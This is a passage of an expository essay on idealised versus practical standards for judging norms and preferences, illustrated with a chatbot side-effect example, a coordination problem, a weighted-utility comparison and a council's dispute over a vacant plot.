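These proposals give a council or a software company more practical guidance than an idealised definition does. Idealised definitions are more useful for explaining how a practice that everyone accepts could be a mistake. Suppose patients and doctors agree that chatbots needn't mention a drug's side effect, because they all believe it is harmless, when in fact it causes deafness. Even if they negotiated this norm fairly, it is a mistake, because the patients would have rejected it if they had known.

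An ideal market helps explain what is wrong with hiring relatives. A deal would raise every family's earnings from 6 to 10, but the families don't make it because none of them will go first. This explanation also suggests a remedy, a rule that binds all the families at once.

We can sometimes compare two options without knowing everything about the ideal. Suppose one policy adds 4 units to Ann's utility and 6 to Ben's, while another adds 5 to hers and 2 to his. If a planner gives Ann *w* times Ben's weight, the first policy is better when 4*w* + 6 > 5*w* + 2, or *w* < 4. Someone who thinks Ann should count equally and someone who thinks she should count three times as much can therefore agree on the policy. They would need to settle their disagreement about weights only if the cutoff fell between 1 and 3.

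Partial information requires more care, because the lesson of the second best applies to knowledge too. A truer picture can move someone's choice away from the one she would make with full information. In the dispute over the vacant plot, Carla wanted the workshop until she learned that Ada would use solvents there. Suppose Ada also plans to install fans that would remove the fumes. Carla then votes for the workshop if she knows about neither the solvents nor the fans, for the garden if she knows only about the solvents, and for the workshop if she knows about both.

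An estimate of Carla's idealised preference is therefore reliable when further facts are unlikely to reverse it. Using more facts doesn't guarantee that the estimate will hold. The council can ask her what would change her mind, and then find out whether it is true.
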